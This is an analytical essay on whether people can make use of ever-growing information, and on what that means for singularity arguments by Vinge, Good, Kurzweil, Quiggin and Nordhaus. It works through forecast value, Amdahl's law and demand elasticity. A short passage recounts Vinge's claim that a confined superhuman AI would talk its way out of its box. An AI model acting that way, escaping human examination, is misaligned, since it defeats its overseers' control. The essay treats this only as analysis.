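# Can people make effective use of unlimited information? An assumption in arguments for a technological singularity

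## The assumption and its place in arguments for a singularity

A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human affairs beyond prediction or control. The term goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. His colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled in 1958 a conversation about accelerating technology and the approach of "some essential singularity", after which human affairs could not go on as before. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge quoted that recollection and gave a date range for the event, writing that he would be surprised if greater than human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. In June 2025 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, declared that "the takeoff has started", a remark that *Will AI kill us all—or just make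 mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) traces to an essay Vinge wrote in 1983.

Arguments for a singularity usually begin with a curve and end with a claim about history. The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, splits any such argument into three parts: a quantity, a claim that its growth will accelerate, and a claim that the accelerating growth will break human history in two. Thorstad's paper is mostly an attack on the growth claim. But the move from growth to a break in history has a difficulty of its own, because a growing quantity changes nothing until somebody does something with it. Where the quantity is information, the argument looks like this when someone writes it out in full:

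- P1: Information grows without limit, and at an accelerating rate.
- P2: The people and institutions that receive it turn each addition into better decisions.
- Conclusion: Society changes as fast as information grows.

P2, the effective-use assumption, is the premise that people and institutions can turn an ever-growing stream of information into better decisions without being limited by their own capacity. A weaker premise, that each addition of information brings some improvement, would not support the conclusion. If each improvement were smaller than the last, information could double every year while decisions improved only slowly, even if every addition were useful. The additions must therefore keep their value as they accumulate, and the recipients must keep pace with them.

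P1 is also open to doubt. Thorstad cites a famous 1960 model that extrapolated world population growth and predicted an infinite population by 2026. But even if P1 is true, the argument depends mostly on P2.

Proponents seldom state P2. Ray Kurzweil, the best known of them, argues from exponential growth in computing to a transformation of human life, and says little separately about the capacity of the people who would have to use that computing. Critics usually state the premise in order to deny it. In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Alfred Nordmann (2008) discussed the "lab on a chip", a device that makes many measurements from one drop of blood. Enthusiasts expected it to transform medical diagnosis. Nordmann answered that the data would be of little use until several other sciences, including physiology and pathology, had advanced a long way, and that doctors already had more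 physiological information than they could put to good use. In *Singularity review repost*, the economist John Quiggin, writing as John Q (2012), complained that advocates ignore or dismiss the slow parts of the economy.

Not everyone who expects a singularity assumes P2. The advocates Quiggin had in mind reply that new technology will make the old limits irrelevant (if people can upload their minds and travel as signals, slow cars no longer matter). That prediction needs its own defence. Vinge more or less conceded the critics' point. He saw superhuman intelligence as the essence of the singularity, and thought that without it the world would get "a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed". He took this idea from the biologist Gunther Stent, whose 1969 book forecast an end of progress.

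### Two routes to a singularity

Vinge's remark separates two arguments that often share a name. The argument from accelerating change depends on the effective-use assumption, because people must read the growing number of results, choose among them, and build the next round of technology. Von Neumann seems to have had this argument in mind, and Vinge noted that he was still thinking of normal progress.

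The other argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, later described this process as cognitive reinvestment, since each gain in intelligence is used to produce more.

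No step of Good's argument involves a person reading anything, so anyone who doubts the argument has to question something else, such as whether each improvement makes the next one easier or harder. The speeds involved would also leave a human reader little time. In one model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, which Thorstad summarises, machine intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and approaches infinity at 18. All the growth beyond the first thousandfold happens in the last tenth of a month, or about three days.

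The effective-use assumption still applies wherever people must understand, approve or adopt what the machines produce. Good wrote that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", but people could use that explanation only if they could follow it. A Roanoke College page of quotations on Good includes the line that such machines "could even make useful political and economic suggestions", which would have an effect only if a legislature or a firm were willing to act on them.

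How much this matters depends on whether people keep examining the machines' results, and Vinge thought they could not do so for long. The engineer Eric Drexler had proposed confining superhuman machines so that people could examine their results and use them safely. In reply, Vinge asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. At that ratio, one day of human examination lasts about 2,700 years for the machine. Vinge concluded that the prisoner would talk its way out. One can also conclude from the same numbers that the outside world changes at the masters' speed for as long as they insist on examining each result. But Vinge also held that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban merely hands it to someone else, and the same pressure would apply to anyone who stops to examine results. Good's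 route avoids the assumption only to the extent that people give up examining them.

### Bush and Simon on information nobody can use

Doubts about effective use are older than Good's paper. In July 1945 Vannevar Bush, who had coordinated the wartime work of some six thousand American scientists, argued in *As We May Think* that publication had run "far beyond our present ability to make real use of the record" (Bush, 1945). Investigators could not find time to grasp the conclusions of thousands of other workers, let alone remember them. His example was Gregor Mendel, whose laws of heredity were lost for a generation because his paper did not reach the few people able to grasp and extend it. Bush assumed that important results were still being lost this way among a mass of trivial ones.

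Bush offered no measurements, though he suspected that comparing the time scholars spend writing with the time they spend reading would give a startling result. He was also optimistic. He blamed the tools, since scholars were still searching the record with methods from the days of square-rigged ships when photocells, advanced photography and electronic tubes were available to transform how they did it. On this view, if people have better means of finding information, their use of it will catch up with the supply.

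Herbert Simon, who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gave a reason why the assumption might not hold. His 1971 lecture, "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World", argues that just as a world full of rabbits is short of lettuce, a world full of information is short of attention, because information consumes the attention of the people who receive it. *Economics of information overload* (Conversable Economist, 2015) quotes Simon's further point that most of the cost of information falls on the recipient. Simon used to ask friends to work out what the *New York Times* cost them, including the time they spent reading it. The answer alarmed them, but not enough to make them cancel, and Simon allowed that the benefits might still be greater than the cost.

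Better tools can make Simon's problem worse. Caulfield (2018), in *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971*, reproduces his story of a Foreign Office whose teletype machines fell behind with incoming dispatches whenever a lot was happening in the world. The ministry bought much higher-capacity line printers. Apparently nobody asked whether the officials, including the foreign minister, could read as much as the new printers would produce.

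Simon drew from this the design rule that an information system relieves its users only if it takes in more of what they had to read than it gives them to read. A unit helps if it "listens and thinks more than it speaks", as he put it in a phrase that *Information and Attention* also quotes. Readers can easily miss that the rule counts only material that others previously received. If a new office reads a hundred pages a day that used to land on the director's desk and sends up ten, it saves the director ninety pages. If it instead reads a thousand pages that nobody used to read and sends up ten, its summary is ten times as concentrated, but the director has ten more pages to read than before.

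The political scientist Karl Deutsch, also on the 1971 panel, observed that attention requires a person to notice what deserves attention, keep track of it, interpret it, choose a response, carry it out and learn from the result. A machine that speeds up the noticing still leaves the person with the other steps. The economist Martin Shubik, another panelist, denied that the best information system is the one that processes the most data. He remarked that one can easily swindle unwary shareholders by sending them financial details and footnotes they do not understand. If Shubik is right, more information can make a decision worse, which P2 rules out.

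These were arguments and anecdotes from people who knew organisations well. Economists later built the idea into formal models. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* (2026) credits Christopher Sims with a 2003 model of economic choice in which people have a limited capacity to process information.

### What a forecast is worth

Bush and Simon were concerned with the reader's limits. Decision theory adds a limit that would hold even for a reader with endless time. The value of information is how much having it beforehand improves a decision's outcome on average, and for any given decision that value has a maximum.

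Suppose a shopkeeper faces a 30% chance of a storm, which would cost 100 if the shop is unprotected. Protection costs 20. Without a forecast, the shopkeeper buys protection, because 20 is less than the expected loss of 30 (30% of 100). With a perfect forecast, the shopkeeper buys protection only when a storm is coming, which happens 30% of the time, so the expected cost falls to 6 (30% of 20). The perfect forecast therefore saves 14 on average, and no forecast of this storm can be worth more than that to the shopkeeper, however much computing power and satellite data go into it.

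The approach to the ceiling matters as much as its height. Suppose a forecast misses a certain share of storms and gives a false alarm on the same share of calm days, and forecasters repeatedly halve that share.

| Share of forecasts that are wrong | Expected cost to the shopkeeper | Value of the forecast | Gain from the last halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 13.60 | 6.40 | |
| 10% | 9.80 | 10.20 | 3.80 |
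| 5% | 7.90 | 12.10 | 1.90 |
| 2.5% | 6.95 | 13.05 | 0.95 |
| 0% | 6.00 | 14.00 | |

Halving the error at regular intervals is exponential progress, the kind celebrated in arguments for a singularity, but the shopkeeper gains half as much each time. All these figures also leave out the time it takes to read the forecast. If the time the shopkeeper spends studying it is worth more than 14, even the perfect forecast does net harm. This is another form of Simon's point about the newspaper.

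The ceiling rises only when new options appear. Say the shopkeeper finds a truck and a warehouse, and can now send the stock inland for the day. That costs 10 if the storm comes, since there would have been few customers anyway, and 40 in lost sales if it does not. Without a forecast, the expected cost of doing this is 31, so the shopkeeper goes on buying protection for 20. With a perfect forecast, the stock goes inland only ahead of real storms and the expected cost drops to 3. The forecast is now worth 17, though the information is no better than before.

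A defender of P2 could correctly reply that the limit on how much information can benefit one shopkeeper facing a storm does not limit the total benefit to society. Society makes millions of decisions, and new information often reveals new options and entirely new decisions. But for the total benefit to keep growing, new information must keep revealing things to do, and people must notice, weigh and carry them out, which depends on the supply of attention.

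### Amdahl's law

Even when information is worth having and someone is free to read it, the decision it informs may be one step in a longer process. The slowest necessary step, the bottleneck, sets the pace for all of it. Quiggin's example was the book he was reviewing, Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*. The American publisher posted it to him in Australia, and it took six weeks to arrive, about as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's day. He could have downloaded many other books in minutes.

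Amdahl's law, which bears the name of the computer designer Gene Amdahl, turns this into arithmetic. If a share p of a task becomes s times faster and the rest stays as it was, the whole task becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. Take a job of ten hours, nine of which are reading and calculation and one of which is a meeting. A machine now does the nine hours' work 1,000 times faster, in about 32 seconds. The meeting still takes an hour. The job as a whole is about 9.9 times faster, and a machine a million times faster would not get it past 10. To make the job a hundred times faster, the organisation would have to fit everything, meeting included, into six minutes.

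Computers themselves have the same problem. Robb Lutton, whose company had sold image-processing software to printers for 13 years, described it in a comment under *The singularity and the knife-edge* (2005), an earlier post by John Q. Processors had been doubling in speed every couple of years, but the time his customers needed to process a job had been halving roughly once a decade, because memory and disks improved much more slowly.

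Amdahl's law applies to a fixed task, but people can change their tasks. A firm with cheap machine hours may drop the meeting or move into work that never required one. How far an economy shifts this way depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily one input or good replaces another as relative prices change. Under the law, if the other steps stay the same, a thousandfold gain in one step does not imply anything close to a thousandfold gain in the result.

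### Three ways round a human limit

If human capacity is the bottleneck, people can respond in broadly three ways: by filtering the information they receive, delegating decisions, or increasing that capacity.

Filtering means passing on to a person only the part of a stream of information that is likely to matter. Simon himself proposed this remedy, and he thought the crucial question about any information system was how much it would allow other people not to see. A filter has to tighten as the stream grows. If it lets through one item in a hundred and the stream doubles every year, then after seven years the filtered stream is larger than the whole stream was at the start. A filter that tightens fast enough to prevent this has to discard an ever larger share, and will eventually discard work as important as Mendel's. Deutsch proposed letting several parts of an organisation hold and pass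 on overlapping information, so that one bottleneck cannot eliminate something important. This redundancy also takes up attention.

Delegation means letting a machine or another person read the information and also make the decision. This avoids relying on the effective-use assumption but doesn't make it true, since the original recipient no longer uses the information. It also gradually turns the argument from accelerating change into something closer to Good's. Any remaining checking then limits the pace. If a person checks one decision in twenty, and a check takes as long as the decision used to, the work can go at most twenty times faster, however fast the machine is. The delegate has limits too. *Accuracy Is Not Welfare* tests AI systems as buyers in a simulated market with two sellers, and caps the number of tokens (the units of text that a language model handles) available to them.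 The sellers disclose every fee, so the difficulty lies in working through complete information, as it does for a human shopper with a long contract.

Vinge hoped that enlarging human capacity might prove easier than building an intelligent machine from nothing. He called this intelligence amplification, and included in it everything from computer networks to links between brain and machine. He thought a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably already get top marks on any existing written intelligence test. But he also wrote that every improvement in people's access to information is "in some sense" an increase over natural intelligence, which again relies on the effective-use assumption. By that reasoning, the Foreign Office's new line printers increased its intelligence in some sense, because they improved its access to information.

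Vinge also discussed direct links to the brain, with rates of about a million bits a second through the optic nerve. Nordmann examined experiments in sending information the other way, from the brain to a computer. In 2002 people could send 2 bits a minute, and by 2006 they could send 40, or about five letters. Enthusiasts extrapolated the trend and predicted that the rate would reach the speed of speech by 2020. Nordmann objected that they had left out how hard the sender had to concentrate on each bit, which made the procedure far more tedious than talking. Vinge doubted that a grid of high-bandwidth receivers would help an adult brain that was already using its existing channels. He suggested that the grid might have to be in place while the brain was still forming in the embryo.

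## Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns and the limits of unenhanced humans

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) forecast that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. He derived that figure from a theory of evolution that he applied to both living things and technology.

In Kurzweil's account, evolution speeds up because each stage supplies better tools for creating the next. Engineers, for example, use computers to design better computers. People also invest more in a technology once it becomes profitable, so the rate of growth itself grows. Each method eventually reaches its limits (he expected chip makers to finish shrinking transistors by 2019), but then another replaces it. He counted five such methods in computing since the machines used for the US census of 1890. By his figures, computing speed per dollar doubled every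 three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

He concluded from trends like these that the overall rate of technical progress doubles about once a decade. The figure of 20,000 years follows from counting each decade at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then contributes 20 years of progress (ten years at double speed), the next 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the last, for a total of 20,460. Smooth doubling gives a total nearer 14,800, which makes little difference to the argument. With either method, about half of the century's progress falls in its last decade. By the end of the 2090s, people would face about a thousand years' worth of new technology every year, or nearly three years' worth every day.

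### A model without readers

Kurzweil also wrote the feedback down as a small mathematical model of computing. V is the computing power that a fixed sum of money buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and C₁ and C₂ are constants:

V = C₁ × W

growth of W per year = C₂ × V

In Kurzweil's model, better knowledge leads to better computers, which produce knowledge faster, and both knowledge and computing power grow exponentially. When he adds exponentially growing spending on computers, the growth rate itself also rises.

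The equation for W contains the effective-use assumption. Each unit of computing power adds the same amount of knowledge per year, however much knowledge already exists, and the equation has no term for people having to read or understand any of it. If designers could make only partial use of extra computing, so that four times the power only doubled the speed at which they learned, knowledge would grow roughly with the square of time, and its percentage growth would shrink every year. If they could absorb only a fixed amount a year, knowledge and computing power would both grow linearly.

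The record of computer design up to 2001 supports Kurzweil's law. Designers evidently kept using better machines to design still better ones, though growing budgets helped them. But they are a fairly small group with a clear goal, and they find out quickly whether a new chip is faster. Kurzweil applied his law to all of technology and then to the economy, where the people who would have to use the new knowledge include hospital managers, farmers and legislators.

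### Where people fall behind

Kurzweil asked whether progress must reach a point where people cannot think fast enough to keep up, and answered, "With regard to unenhanced humans, clearly so." He estimated that all human brains together can perform about 10²⁶ calculations a second, and he expected that figure never to change much. He also said that someone who has learned French or read *War and Peace* cannot download that knowledge to a friend, who has to acquire it in the same painstaking way.

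Kurzweil therefore rejects P2 for people as they are, but he predicts that technology will enhance them. He expected that by about 2030 engineers would be able to build robots the size of blood cells. Billions of these would travel through the brain's capillaries, exchange signals with neurons and with one another, and add new connections to the brain's existing hundred trillion. He imagined a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's and thinking a thousand times faster, so that a year would be like a millennium to them. They would start by inventing ways to become even more intelligent. Once they were thinking a million times faster, they would make a century of progress in an hour.

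Relying on implants makes the singularity depend on a particular technology, whereas the original argument relied only on a general trend. The implants would have to improve people's judgement as well as their memory, without requiring the exhausting concentration that Nordmann noticed in early brain-computer interfaces.

It is also hard to distinguish this kind of merging from delegation. Kurzweil expected nonbiological thinking to be trillions of trillions of times more powerful than biological thinking by 2100. If a living brain contributes so little to a mind, the machine part does practically all the reading and deciding. Kurzweil counts the whole as human because it descends from human civilisation. A sceptic could accept every technical detail and still call this Good's intelligence explosion, with people connected to the machines but contributing very little.

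Kurzweil's timetable also leaves about three decades in which the argument still depends on the assumption that people can make effective use of unlimited information. If the rate of progress doubles every decade from 2001, it reaches about seven and a half times its 2001 level by 2030, and until then unenhanced people have to make use of all that progress. Kurzweil made a forecast about the same decades that we can now check.

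### Twenty per cent growth

He held that the underlying rate of economic growth would "continue to double approximately every decade". The US Federal Reserve at the time regarded 3.5% a year as the fastest safe rate. Kurzweil thought that much too cautious, and he ridiculed the planners of the social security system for assuming 3.5% growth for the next fifty years. If 3.5% doubles every ten years, it becomes 7% in 2011, 14% in 2021, and in 2026

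3.5% × 2^(25/10) ≈ 20%.

An economy on that path would be roughly nine times as large in 2026 as it was in 2001. At a constant annual growth rate of 3.5%, it would be about 2.4 times as large.

US GDP grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the US Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). An annual rate is the growth that a full year at the quarter's pace would bring. The rate for the previous quarter was 2.2%. Brown (2026), in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter*, charts quarterly rates between 0.1% and 4.3% since the start of 2025. Even the highest of these is little more than a fifth of the rate Kurzweil's rule requires.

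Starting from 3.5% favors the forecast, because that figure was a policy limit and Kurzweil noted that actual growth had recently passed 5%. The same doubling rate starting from 5% gives about 28% in 2026.

Kurzweil argued that disappointing growth statistics leave out improvements in quality. A $1,000 computer in 2001 was far better than one at the same price ten years earlier. He cited an estimate by the economists Pete Klenow and Mark Bils that existing goods had been improving by 1.5% a year, while the official inflation figures allowed for only 0.5%. Correcting for this would add a percentage point to growth, and entirely new products would add something more. With the extra point, the latest figure becomes 5.3%. For the forecast to be right, the statistics would have to be leaving out more than 15 points a year.

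So the economy's growth rate did not double every decade. Computing became enormously cheaper over the same 25 years, which suggests that the prediction failed at the step from cheaper computing to faster economic growth, the step that relies on the effective-use assumption. But the growth figures cannot show that human capacity was the obstacle. Demand for computing may have been limited, and plenty of work is slow for reasons unrelated to reading. The figures also don't refute Good's argument or rule out much faster growth later, when machines do more of the work. A defender of Kurzweil's law could move the starting date, so that growth of 3.5% begins doubling every decade in 2026 and reaches 20% in 2051. The defender would then have to explain why a law that Kurzweil traced back to the first living cells did not hold for 25 years.

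### Complexity and overload

Some critics think technological change never accelerated much. Nordmann compared his own life with that of his grandmother, who was born in the 1880s and died in the 1960s. She saw the arrival of electric light, cars, aeroplanes, antibiotics and the computer, and child mortality in industrialised countries fell by 80% during her lifetime. Nordmann, born in 1956, thought he had seen much less change. A reader called TomC commented under the article that he had shared this impression until he made a long list of everything that had changed since about 1957, from pacemakers to container shipping. Such arguments depend heavily on which inventions one picks.

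Nordmann makes a stronger point about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. The law held partly because the semiconductor industry adopted it as a plan and spent vast sums to keep to it, so one cannot assume that other fields will follow the same curve without a similar effort. He also observes that scientific projects now combine so many disciplines that specialists have to take one another's claims on trust. A physiologist cannot check an electronics engineer's claims, for example, and neither has much incentive to challenge an exaggeration. Researchers who rely on results they cannot judge may think that they are using the information well, whereas doctors with more data than they can use at least know that they are ignoring some of it.

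The programmer Ian Lance Taylor (2006), in *Singularity, Schmingularity*, attributed the limit to complexity. He argued that people resist what they do not understand, so a new technology spreads widely only after it becomes familiar. He added that people also resist technology that threatens their interests. He thought that artificial intelligence was the one invention that might really speed up progress, since people could copy it and direct it at a problem. He saw no reason to expect it soon, a judgement that has not held up, but he thought that human resistance would limit the pace of change even if it came.

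Taylor then gave a good reason to doubt his own argument. He had just bought a child's plastic swimming pool. People had extracted the oil, others had shaped the plastic, probably in China, and a chain of middlemen had brought the pool to a shop. Each step was complicated enough to occupy specialists, but Taylor didn't need to understand any of them. He called such arrangements abstractions, a programmer's term for a simple surface that hides a complicated interior. Because of them, it hardly matters that nobody today can know nearly all the technology of their time, as Leonardo da Vinci could have.

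This counts in favour of P2, at least for institutions. A society can use far more knowledge than any of its members could hold, but it still needs people who understand each hidden part and notice when the simplification is misleading. In July 2006, about two years before the banking crisis, Taylor wrote that he suspected the simplification had become dangerous in modern financial markets.

Francis Heylighen (2002), in *Complexity and Information Overload in Society*, accepted that progress is accelerating and argued that its efficiency causes overload. People keep finding ways to do more with less, which the inventor Buckminster Fuller called ephemeralization. Heylighen estimated that a courier who took a month to deliver a letter transmitted about 0.03 bits a second. By 2002, the best fibre-optic links carried billions. But less friction also lets the effects of any event travel further.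 A billiard cue barely moves a ball of soft clay, but if it hits a billiard ball on a crowded table, many others start rolling. In a low-friction economy, distant events affect more people, who must follow more news to foresee what will happen to them. The need for information rises with the supply, and the human decision-maker remains what Heylighen called the "fundamental bottleneck".

New options, like the shopkeeper's truck and warehouse, also take time to evaluate. Heylighen's "opportunity overload" occurs when people have thousands of options, some worthless and a few dangerous, and no time to compare them.

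His most concrete case is the stock market crash of 1987. Trading programs sold shares as prices fell, which pushed prices lower and set off more selling, before anyone could work out what the shares were worth. The investigators recommended building delays into the programs so that people could still judge what was going on.

Heylighen also blamed overload for part of the delay between the arrival of computers in offices, around 1980, and the first visible gains in productivity, from about 1995. He recognised that ordinary inertia could explain much of this delay, since electric power had also taken about 20 years. Because the gains did come, the episode suggests that overload can postpone the use of a technology without preventing it. Kurzweil saw the same rise in productivity as the start of an explosion.

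### Fast minds in a slow world

Kurzweil could answer most of this by saying that enhanced people will handle more complexity. The philosopher Max More, who looked forward to becoming superintelligent himself, argued in 1998 that this might not be enough. A very fast mind would still need money and the cooperation of others, and would mostly have to work at the pace of the slower organisations around it. Businesses had used computers for decades before productivity seemed to improve, because they first had to redesign their work to suit the computers. More expected "a Surge, not a Singularity". He thought a few superintelligences would make little difference to the world, while millions working together would bring impressively fast improvement but no sudden break.

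This is Amdahl's law applied to organisations instead of processors. More made an exception for a world in which advanced robots and nanotechnology arrive before superintelligence, because physical changes could then happen faster.

Vinge replied to More that he still expected an extremely fast transition, though he hoped for a slow one, which would be much safer. In his answers to other commentators, he suggested that superhuman beings would probably soon have their own infrastructure and depend little on the people who stayed behind. He added that new technology would be so much better, and so easy to install, that people would have to adopt it even where they had invested hugely in the old. Vinge presented these ideas as conjecture. They describe how machines might escape More's brakes, but give no reason to think the brakes would fail while machines still depend on human organisations.

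In the same reply, Vinge described a way the singularity might never happen. Under what he called "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", the effectiveness of software would grow only with the logarithm of hardware power, because very large systems are difficult to coordinate. Each doubling of hardware power would then add the same fixed amount of effectiveness, so exponential growth in hardware would bring only linear growth in what machines can do. Vinge did not claim that this was true, and he admitted that he had no measure of effectiveness. He would bet on the Counterpoint if engineers went on designing every step of their software, but he thought a singularity was likely if they turned to methods more like biology, whose results they could not fully determine in advance. By that test, the evidence now favours a singularity, since engineers train today's leading AI systems on data instead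 of writing out their behaviour line by line.

### Slow experiments

Kevin Kelly, the founding executive editor of *Wired*, raised a similar-sounding but different objection in *Thinkism* in late 2008. He used the word "thinkism" for the belief that intelligence alone solves problems. Kelly imagined that a machine smarter than any human appears on 12 February 2045, Kurzweil's 97th birthday, and asked what would happen the next day. His answer was "not much." Nobody can work out how cells age by reading all the existing literature and thinking hard, because the literature does not contain the answer. Someone has to run experiments on living things, which take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would still learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider.

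A reader with unlimited capacity would not help, because the results do not exist yet, so Kelly's objection counts against P1, the premise about the growth of information. Unlike an argument about slow readers, it applies to Good's machines as much as to people.

*Think Twice* (2013), a reply to Kelly, argues that better thinkers need less data. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a picture of 6 by 7 pixels, or about 168 bits. This supports the argument less than it seems to, because the participants had presumably seen Napoleon many times before. They only needed the 168 bits to distinguish him from other faces they knew, whereas someone studying an unfamiliar disease would have no such memories to draw on.

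The reply is more persuasive about experiments. Researchers could run them faster, make each one more efficient, run many at once and choose them better, so that ten might replace a thousand. The Second World War produced radar, jet aircraft, ballistic missiles, nuclear weapons and general-purpose computers within six years. *Think Twice* estimates that innovation in those years was three or four times faster than normal, but concedes that the exact figure is subjective. A superintelligence would gain less in this way if many experiments had to wait for the results of earlier ones. Even a thousand laboratories testing drugs at the same time could not find out in a week whether one of the drugs adds ten years to a human life.

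*Think Twice* also points out that the Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to build a hot-air balloon, and that nobody is known to have flown one until 1783. This counts against Kelly because it is evidence that a better mind could find a great deal in what people already know. It is also evidence against P2, because people had the necessary knowledge for many centuries without using it.

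## Quiggin's and Nordhaus's economic tests for a singularity

When the price of something falls, people usually buy more of it, and economists can judge from their spending how much more use they have found for it. Quiggin applied this idea to computing in a September 2005 post, *The singularity and the knife-edge*. He accepted that computers might become a thousand times more powerful in twenty years, and asked how that would affect the economy. If computers went on doing mostly the same jobs, only faster, computing would become practically free, its contribution to growth would shrink towards zero, and the rest of the economy would carry on as usual. But digital methods might instead replace older ones in one activity after another, as they had in photography and music, and each of those activities would then start to improve at the pace of computing.

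Productivity in communications had grown by 4 or 5% a year for decades. Quiggin estimated that from about 1990, technical progress ran at 70% a year for anything that could be sent in digital form. He thought a few years of such growth across the whole economy might not amount to Kurzweil's singularity, but would make most existing economic calculations pointless.

Quiggin argues that which of these futures arrives depends on the elasticity of demand for computation, which measures how strongly the amount people buy responds to the price. As the price falls, computing's share of the economy grows if the elasticity is above one, because people increase their purchases by more than enough to offset the lower price, and shrinks if it is below one. Growth continues at its familiar rate of around 3% only if the elasticity stays very close to one, a condition economists call a knife-edge. In 2005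 Quiggin guessed that the elasticity was "a bit greater than one, but not a lot", because information technology had taken a much larger share of investment while the part of the economy it drove was still small.

### How a falling price changes spending

The arithmetic is simplest with two goods, information and everything else. Let p be the price of information relative to the price of everything else, and q the quantity of information that people buy relative to everything else. If the elasticity of substitution, σ, is constant, then

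q = k × p^(−σ)

where k is a constant that depends on people's tastes. Spending is price times quantity, so the ratio of spending on information to spending on everything else is

p × q = k × p^(1−σ).

When the relative price changes, the spending ratio therefore changes by the same factor raised to the power 1 − σ.

Suppose information starts at 10% of spending, a ratio of 1 to 9, and its relative price falls 1,000-fold. With an elasticity of 0.5, the ratio is multiplied by the square root of 0.001, or about 0.032, and information's share of spending falls to 0.35%. With an elasticity of 1.5, the ratio rises about 32-fold, and the share rises to 78%.

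| Elasticity of substitution | Growth in the relative quantity of information | Information's final share of spending |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 32-fold | 0.35% |
| 0.9 | 500-fold | 5.3% |
| 1 | 1,000-fold | 10% |
| 1.1 | 2,000-fold | 18% |
| 1.5 | 32,000-fold | 78% |

In every row, people use much more information. At an elasticity of 0.9, they use 500 times as much, but its share of their spending still falls by almost half. The share shrinks because use grows more slowly than the price falls, so a shrinking share does not mean that people have stopped finding uses for information.

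The shares matter because total consumption grows at the average of each good's growth rate, weighted by its share of spending. If productivity in information rises 10% a year and nothing else improves, the price of information takes about 70 years to fall 1,000-fold. Total consumption grows by 1% a year at the start. By the end, it grows by 0.035% a year if the elasticity is 0.5, and by 7.8% if it is 1.5. A higher elasticity can make growth much faster, but never faster than the 10% rate at which productivity in information rises, so demand cannot make growth accelerate without limit.

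The economist William Nordhaus drew the same distinction in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2017). He started from the "cost disease" that William Baumol described in the 1960s. Baumol noticed that activities whose productivity hardly rises, such as live performance, tend to take a growing share of spending, which slows overall growth. Nordhaus called the opposite case, in which spending shifts to the fast-improving sectors, "growth euphoria".

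Nordhaus looked for elastic demand in US consumer spending from 1929 to 2012, which official statistics divide into 89 categories. If demand were elastic, the categories whose prices fell fastest would have taken a growing share of spending. They took a slightly smaller one. For 1948 to 1969, his estimate implies an elasticity of only about 0.1. For 1929 to 1948, it implies about 0.75, but is so uncertain that the true figure could have been one or more. Over the whole period, he found substitution clearly inelastic. Spending patterns changed so slowly that they reduced growth by only about 0.1 percentage points a year.

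Information goods did somewhat better. Nordhaus picked out six categories, including telephones, internet services and information equipment, whose prices fell steadily and whose share of spending rose in every period he examined. But when he compared the six with one another, he found no consistent pattern of elastic demand. Their share could also have grown without an elasticity above one, because people became richer or companies introduced new products.

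### The price of reading

One reason for inelastic demand is that using information takes time. If a report costs $1 and takes 15 minutes to read, its full cost to a reader who values an hour at $20 is $6, of which $5 is the reader's time. If the price falls 1,000-fold, to a tenth of a cent, the full cost drops only to a little over $5.

Suppose this reader responds strongly to the full cost, with an elasticity of 1.5. The reader then reads about 31% more reports and spends 0.13 cents on them for every dollar spent before. An economist who saw only the money prices would calculate an elasticity of about 0.04 and conclude that the reader had almost no use for more information. The actual obstacle is the time it takes to read, as Simon pointed out to his friends who subscribed to the *New York Times*.

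Nordhaus found the same pattern in photography. With a camera in every phone, he noted, taking one more photo requires essentially nothing but time. Google's chief economist, Hal Varian, estimated that people around the world were taking 20 times as many photos as before. People still need time to look at them. Nordhaus valued the benefit at roughly $25 billion a year as of 2015, which is a lot of money but a small gain for such a large fall in cost.

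If software reads the reports instead, nobody has to spend the 15 minutes. With the same elasticity of 1.5, demand would rise about 32,000-fold instead of by a third. The measured elasticity can therefore rise from far below one to far above it even if people can absorb no more than before. Computing would then take over the economy, as in Quiggin's second scenario, but because people had delegated the reading to software, and the effective-use assumption would be as doubtful as before.

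So the elasticity of demand tests the assumption only indirectly. Demand would be inelastic if attention were scarce, but also if people wanted food and housing, which information cannot replace. Elastic demand could come from machines that buy information and use it themselves, or from waste. A reader of Quiggin's post gave the example of a light switch replaced by a button that makes a small computer send a message to a server, which sends messages to more small computers in the light sockets. People buy far more computation to do what the switch did.

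### Nordhaus's model of production

Growth without limit has to come from production. In Nordhaus's model, an economy makes a single product, which people can either consume or invest. It uses labour, L, which grows slowly or not at all, and information capital, K, such as computers and software. A is the productivity of that capital, and it rises quickly. If α is capital's share of national income, then

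growth of output = α × (growth of A + growth of K) + (1 − α) × growth of L.

Long-run growth depends on how α, capital's share, changes, and that depends on how readily information capital can replace labour. If the elasticity of substitution between them is below one, capital's share shrinks towards zero, and output eventually grows no faster than the workforce. If it is exactly one, the share stays constant and growth is steady. For example, with a capital share of one third and A rising 10% a year, output per worker grows 5% a year indefinitely. If the elasticity is above one, capital's share rises towards 100%, and growth keeps accelerating.

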